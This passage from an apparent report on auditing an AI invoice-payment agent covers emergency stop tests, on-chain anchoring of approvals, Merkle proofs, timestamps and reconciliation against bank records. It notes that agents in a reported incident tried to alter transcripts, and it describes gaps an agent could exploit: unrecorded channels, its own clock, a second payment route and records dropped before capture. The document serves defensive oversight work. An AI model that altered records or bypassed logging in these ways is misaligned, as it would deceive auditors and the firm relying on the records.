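Token votes are usually too slow for an emergency. If a vote lasts three days and a two-day delay follows, the agent will make about 1,700 payments before it stops, about 17 of them wrong. The delay protects the firm from a hostile vote, but it also prevents a quick stop. Somebody therefore needs the power to pause the agent at once. That power should not include moving money or changing the rules, so that anyone who steals the key can only cause a delay.

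The assessor should choose when to run the stop test, give no warning, and run at least one test at night or on a weekend. The assessor first fills the queue with harmless payments to a test account. The person responsible then gives the order to stop through the normal channel, and the assessor notes when the agent makes its last proposal and when the last payment leaves the bank. The response time runs from the order to the last payment. If the order comes at 14:00 and the last payment leaves at 15:30, the response time is 90 minutes, even if the proposals end at 14:02. An agent that works round the clock would make about 20 payments in that time.

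The assessor should then check that the agent's passwords no longer work, that no scheduled payments remain and that no second copy is running. It's also worth finding out who can restart the agent and whether they need permission. At least one test should take place without help from the firm's engineers, because outside overseers may need to stop the agent when the firm wants to keep it running.

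## Checking what an on-chain record proves

An auditor usually arrives months after the validators voted and the agent paid the invoices, so most checks depend on records. Anchoring those records on-chain lets the auditor detect later changes, but the auditor needs other evidence to determine whether the records were originally accurate and whether any are missing.

Brömme describes a six-step pipeline for such records: capture, canonicalise, hash, anchor, certify and verify. The September 2026 paper proposes an architecture but does not test it empirically, so it has no figures for how often the steps fail or how much they slow a system down. The techniques it combines are much older, since researchers were proposing ways to timestamp digital documents around 1990.

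### One approval, from capture to verification

Suppose the agent proposes to pay €4,000 to a supplier called Müller. Maria and two other validators approve the payment, two reject it, and the money goes out. The pipeline would handle the approval as follows:

1. The firm's logging software captures the event by putting the payment details, a hash of the invoice and the five signed votes into one approval file.
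2. Software canonicalises the file, which means rewriting it in a fixed format.
3. Software hashes the result.
4. The firm anchors the hash on a blockchain, usually together with many others.
5. Software issues a certificate that identifies the blockchain entry and explains how to check the file against it.
6. Months later, the auditor verifies the file by repeating the second and third steps and comparing the result with the blockchain.

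The fixed format matters because programs can write the same facts in different ways. One may put the amount before the payee and another after it, or one may write 4000 and another 4000.00. A person would read both versions the same way, but their hashes would be completely different, and the auditor might mistake a formatting difference for tampering. For files in JSON, a common data format, Brömme points to a published scheme that always produces the same bytes from the same data. The rules also need to cover times, attachments, blacked-out passages and character encoding. The "ü" in Müller, for example, can have two encodings that look identical on a screen.

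The auditor should also check which fields the format includes. If it leaves out the account number, someone could change the account without changing the hash.

The firm has to keep the approval file, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. The auditor should read the blockchain with independent software, since a vendor's own website could display whatever hash makes the check succeed.

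### How one hash covers 10,000 approvals

The firm can cover all the month's approvals with one blockchain entry. Software can pair up the 10,000 hashes and hash each pair, which leaves 5,000, then repeat this to get 2,500, and continue until one hash remains after 14 rounds. This last hash is called the Merkle root, and the whole structure is a Merkle tree. The firm only has to anchor the root, because changing any of the 10,000 files would change it.

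To prove that the Müller approval is in the tree, the firm gives the auditor the hash that was paired with it in each round. At 32 bytes each, these 14 hashes take up 448 bytes, compared with 320,000 bytes for the full list. The auditor hashes the approval file, combines the result with the first of the 14 hashes, combines that result with the second, and continues to the top. If the final hash matches the anchored root, the file was in the tree.

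The proof grows slowly as the tree gets larger. If the firm put all 50,000 individual votes in the tree instead, each proof would need 16 hashes. Brömme's examples use longer, 64-byte hashes, which would make the proof for an approval 896 bytes. The auditor doesn't have to see the other 9,999 approvals, and if the firm salts the hashes, the proof shouldn't reveal anything about them.

Humans.ai's plan left a gap before anchoring, and its length depends on how often the firm anchors a root. With one root a month, an approval from the first day could be changed without detection for about 30 days. Anchoring a root every night would shorten the gap to at most a day. Each nightly tree would hold about 330 approvals, and a proof would take nine hashes.

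Brömme suggests putting routine events in periodic batches and anchoring important ones, such as human approvals, immediately or individually. If each blockchain entry cost $0.50, a firm with 10,000 approvals a month would pay $5,000 a month to anchor each approval separately, compared with about $15 to anchor one root each night.

### What the anchored time establishes

A successful check shows that the file existed by the time of anchoring, which is not the time when Maria voted. Brömme defines the time of anchoring as the moment when anyone can verify that the blockchain includes the hash and, on blockchains where entries become final, the entry has become final.

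This matters when the firm claims that people approved a payment before it went out. Suppose the bank sent Müller's money at 10:00 and the firm anchored the day's root at midnight. If the firm had collected the votes at 18:00 and written an earlier time in the file, the proof would look the same. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for AI agents, warns of a similar problem with agents that control their own clocks and recommends comparing their timestamps with those of outside systems.

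To show that the approval came first, the payment software could wait for an outside timestamp before it releases the money. A public blockchain might take minutes to provide one, while a timestamp service can usually do it in about a second. The firm could use the service for each approval and still anchor a root on the blockchain overnight.

A blockchain can also help show that a file isn't older than its stated date. If Maria's device includes the hash of the latest block in what it signs, she must have signed after that block appeared, because nobody could have known its hash earlier. This would rule out a stock of votes signed in advance.

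The order of entries on a blockchain is weak evidence of the order of events. Brömme notes that when several agents submit entries at once, the order can depend on fees, network delays and batching. All the approvals under one root also share the same anchored time. If the auditor needs to know whether someone phoned Müller before or after the vote, the firm has to number the events as they happen and link each to the one before. Even then, the links show the order in which the firm's system recorded the events, not that one caused another.

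### False entries at capture

A ledger can preserve false entries as well as true ones. The difficulty of getting reliable facts from the outside world onto a blockchain is known as the oracle problem. In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) trace it to the requirement that every computer on the network be able to repeat a program's calculation and get the same result. The program can therefore read only what is already on the blockchain, so it can't check, for example, whether someone really sent an invoice.

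If a fraudster forged the invoice, the anchored hash proves only that the firm recorded that forgery. The logging software could also record the wrong account number or leave out the two votes against the payment. *VTL* (2026), a draft format for sensor data, describes this limit well when it promises an audit "from the admitted bytes onward".

If Maria's device signs her vote before it reaches the firm's software, the software can't change her "no" to a "yes" without invalidating the signature. It can still discard the vote, so the approval file should include a list of all five validators, signed by whoever drew the panel. An auditor who finds only three votes will then know that two are missing.

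Brömme also recommends keeping signing keys in secure hardware and giving different people control of the agent and the record. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, has the log's operator sign each entry so that an agent can't forge its own history. But the operator may still sign false information that the agent supplied. Brömme points out that all the keys may be stored in the same compromised environment, so requiring several keys for each entry adds protection only if separate parties hold them.

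Esposito and colleagues list four common ways to vet outside data: combining several sources, requiring stakes, rewarding honest reports and tracking reputations. The last three have the same problems as paying and rating human validators. Combining sources works better for an invoice, because software can compare the account number with the supplier's contract and with the name on the bank account. But three databases that all copied the number from the same forged invoice would count as one source.

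One design shows the limits of cryptographic proof. An AI system examines signed satellite images to decide whether a forest still stands, and a mathematical proof shows that the system did the calculation correctly. A jury can settle disputes. The proof doesn't show that the images are genuine or that the AI's answer is right, so the design still relies on whoever supplied and signed the images.

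Investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident reported that AI agents had attempted to change transcripts. A hash anchored outside the agents' reach would expose such changes, but only if the firm had recorded the true version and anchored its hash first. If an agent alters the transcript before the software hashes it, the on-chain hash will match the altered version. A hash also can't reveal messages that agents send through a channel nobody records.

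An auditor can directly test whether a firm's approval files correctly record what validators did. A few validators could cast 20 votes prearranged with the auditor, including several rejections and one vote that arrives too late to count. The auditor then compares the files with a private list of what the validators did.

### Records that are missing

The simplest protection against omissions is to number the approvals. If number 4,813 follows number 4,811, one is missing. Each file can also contain the hash of the previous file, so removing or reordering files breaks a link. The firm could repair the links by recalculating every later hash, but the new hashes wouldn't match a root it had already anchored.

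Sharif's format links entries in this way. The last entry of a session contains a hash that covers the whole session, and Sharif recommends storing this hash in a separate system, such as a blockchain. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes numbering the entries as well and giving them to an independent custodian, which rejects any that are out of sequence. An auditor then checks that:

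- the content of each entry matches its hash;
- the link to the previous entry is intact;
- the operator's signature is valid;
- the entry's number is exactly one higher than the last.

The signature in Emirdag's format belongs to the organisation that operates the agent, so it isn't evidence that Maria voted. In Sharif's format, the field that records a human intervention is optional. A log could therefore pass every check in either format and still contain no evidence that a person reviewed anything.

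Cutting off the end of a log can also go unnoticed. If someone removes the last 60 of 10,000 entries, the other 9,940 still have consecutive numbers and intact links. According to *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft by Emek Can Doğru on checking access records, detecting the cut requires a figure from outside the file. The firm can provide one by anchoring the number of approvals along with each root.

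None of this reveals that an approval never existed. Doğru (2026) points out in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* that linked hashes reveal nothing about records nobody created. If the agent has a second route to the bank, a payment sent that way never receives a number, so it leaves no gap in the numbering.

Emirdag argues that a gap in the numbers, or an odd time, would expose suppression even if an attacker controlled the capture software. That is true only if the event already had a number when the attacker suppressed it. In Emirdag's design, either the capture software or the custodian assigns the number while recording the event, so an attacker who drops the event earlier leaves no gap.

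The firm could reduce this problem by numbering each proposal before it draws a panel. The auditor could also use the numbers to check whether the firm had sent rejected payments to new panels until one approved them. But payments that bypass the queue would not be numbered, and the auditor can find them only by comparing the approvals with an independent source.

### 10,000 payments and 9,940 approvals

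For the invoice agent, the best independent source is the bank's list of executed payments. Suppose the October list has 10,000 payments, but the firm has only 9,940 approval files. The files are numbered consecutively, the links are intact, and every proof leads to an anchored root.

Subtraction suggests that 60 approvals are missing. The auditor, however, has software match each payment to an approval by reference number, account and amount, and gets these results:

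| Result of the match | Number |
|---|---|
| The payment and the approval agree | 9,920 |
| The reference and amount agree, but the money went to a different account | 8 |
| The payment has no approval | 72 |
| The approval has no payment | 12 |

So 80 payments lack a valid approval, not 60. Part of the shortfall was hidden by 12 approvals that had no payment, perhaps because the firm cancelled those orders. The eight payments to different accounts are the most alarming, because someone or something changed the account after the validators approved it.

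The 72 payments without approvals need investigating, but they don't prove wrongdoing. According to Doğru, the same result can arise because someone bypassed the controls, the software failed to save a record, or the two sources cover different activities. In this example, 40 of the payments might be rent and bank charges that another department paid from the same account. Another 25 might date from a two-hour failure of the logging software, in which case the validators' devices may still hold copies of the signed votes. That would leave seven unexplained payments to investigate first. The firm could avoid some of this work by giving the agent its own bank account, so that every payment on the list should have an approval.

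A nearly complete record can still omit many of the wrong payments, because someone who makes a fraudulent payment has a reason to keep it out of the record. If the record has 9,940 approvals for 10,000 payments, the 60 payments without approvals could account for a large share of the month's 100 wrong payments.

An auditor who samples only the approval files will never find a payment that has no file. Sampling from the bank's list is better, but a random sample of 100 payments would have only about a 55 per cent chance of including any of the 80 without a file. Software can check all 10,000 payments against the approval files, so there is little reason to sample at this stage.

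Doğru's procedure is for database access and would be too lenient for payments. It treats a type of activity as covered if at least one record exists for the data involved, because one request can legitimately cause several database operations. Under that rule, one approved invoice from Müller could cover a second payment to Müller that nobody approved. Each payment therefore needs its own approval.

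The comparison also depends on the two sources being independent. The auditor should get the list directly from the bank and ask for every account the agent can use. Doğru acknowledges that the method is much weaker when one company controls both records, because it can alter both. *Disclosure Evidence* adds that whoever writes the matching rules can use them to exclude awkward cases. The auditor should see the rules and all the exclusions, and the firm should anchor the result of each comparison so that it can't later discard a bad result.

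Many AI systems have no equivalent of the bank's list. If an AI gives medical advice, for example, there may be no independent count of its answers. An outside model provider's bill might give a rough total of the requests, but it wouldn't show which answers a person had approved. Practical experience is also limited. Doğru reports one implementation of the method, in use at a single site since July 2026.

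### Blockchains, timestamps and transparency logs

A firm can anchor its hashes without a public blockchain. Brömme accepts that the approach would work with other systems, provided the firm makes clear whom an outsider has to trust.

A permissioned ledger lets only approved members add entries. A trusted timestamp is simpler. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the firm sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. A transparency log is an append-only public log that outsiders can check. It needs no token or blockchain. Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

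| System | Whom one must trust | Cost and delay | Privacy | If an operator rewrites or withholds entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain | Most of the network's computing power or stake | A variable fee per entry; usually minutes, sometimes an hour for greater certainty | Everyone can see the hashes and when they appeared | Rewriting is very hard on a large network; the firm can still fail to submit entries |
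| Permissioned ledger | The members who run it | Members pay to run it; usually seconds | Usually only members can see entries | Enough members acting together can rewrite it or refuse entries |
| Trusted timestamp | The authority and the security of its key | Little or nothing per stamp; about a second | The authority sees only the hash | The authority could sign a false time; the firm can discard stamps it dislikes |
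| Transparency log | The log's operator, and outsiders who check it | Hosting or a subscription; seconds to hours | Depends on whether the firm submits files or hashes | Outsiders who kept old roots can detect rewriting; the operator can refuse entries |

A transparency log also uses a Merkle tree. Its operator regularly signs a new root and can provide a short proof that the new tree contains everything in the old one. If the operator deletes an entry, this proof fails for anyone who kept an earlier root. A dishonest operator might show the auditor one version of the log and the firm's customers another, so the auditor and customers need to compare the roots they receive. If nobody does this, the log is much closer to an ordinary database.

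Certificate Transparency also deals with omissions in a way that a firm could copy. Major web browsers reject certificates that come without proof of logging, so a website that avoids the log loses visitors. If the firm's bank similarly refused any payment without a receipt from the log, the agent couldn't make unrecorded payments through that bank. This protection comes from the bank's refusal, so it would be just as effective if the log were a blockchain.

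*CLL* (2026), a draft whose title stands for "Checkpointed Local Log", argues that private records can't go into a public log and that registering each record would be too expensive or slow for a system that produces thousands a day. It proposes keeping the log private and sending out only a small signed summary of its history. Emirdag warns that even when the contents are hidden, the times and numbers of entries can reveal how busy an agent is. Publishing a single root each night would hide most of that.

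### The status of the IETF's work on agent records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group, SCITT, on transparency logs. The group's general design, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. *SCITT Architecture* (2026), a pre-publication copy, compares registering a signed statement to having it notarised. The log's operator checks that the statement meets a set policy and then records it permanently. The standard was written for supply chains in general, so following it doesn't show that a vendor's records contain what an auditor of an AI agent needs.

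The proposals by Emirdag and Sharif define records for AI agents, but both are individual drafts, not standards. Anyone can submit such a draft. It expires after six months unless the writer renews it, and under its standard notice people should cite it only as work in progress. The IETF's page *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists the second version of Emirdag's draft, dated 12 October 2026, among 39 related documents rather than the group's own. Sharif's draft, which isn't on that list, was renewed on 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

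A vendor can truthfully say that its logs follow an IETF draft, but calling them "IETF-standard agent records" would be misleading. Emirdag and Sharif each explain how their drafts relate to the AI Act. Emirdag states that this explanation is not a claim of compliance, while Sharif still assumes in the March 2026 version that the logging duties start in August 2026.

### When a public blockchain is worth using

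A public blockchain is most useful in a dispute between parties who don't trust any one record keeper. Suppose the firm, the validator network, an insurer and suppliers in several countries disagree about what the validators approved. Any log operator they choose might depend on one of them for business. Emirdag concedes that if the firm and the custodian of its records collude, they can invent, suppress or change evidence, and anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts won't detect it. If the custodian also anchors its roots on a large public blockchain, the two can still invent new entries but can't secretly rewrite old ones.

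A public blockchain also gives everyone the same root, which they can check without anyone's permission, even if the vendor goes bankrupt. The fees for publishing a root each night would probably be small compared with the cost of 50,000 votes a month. If a smart contract holds the money, the approvals must be in a form it can read, which an ordinary log doesn't provide by itself.

These advantages depend on which blockchain is used. A small one may have few independent servers, and it may shut down before the auditor checks the record. Even on a large one, the community can agree to undo past transactions, as Ethereum's did in 2016, though it could hardly do so in secret.

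A firm with a single auditor can do as well with a much simpler method, which is to send the auditor each night's root (32 bytes, or less than 12 kilobytes a year). If the firm later changes an approval, its hash will no longer lead to the root in the auditor's files. The auditor doesn't need to trust the firm, a blockchain or a timestamp authority to detect the change. Other people would have to trust the auditor, so if the evidence may be used in court, the firm could also get timestamps from two unrelated authorities or use an independent transparency log.

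A permissioned ledger makes sense if its members, such as the firm, its bank and its largest suppliers, have opposing interests, but not if the vendor controls who takes part.

Whichever system a vendor uses, the auditor can pick an approval at random and try to verify it without the vendor's website or servers. The auditor should need only the approval file, its certificate, publicly available software and a root from an independent source. If the check works only on the vendor's page, the auditor is still trusting the vendor to report the result correctly.
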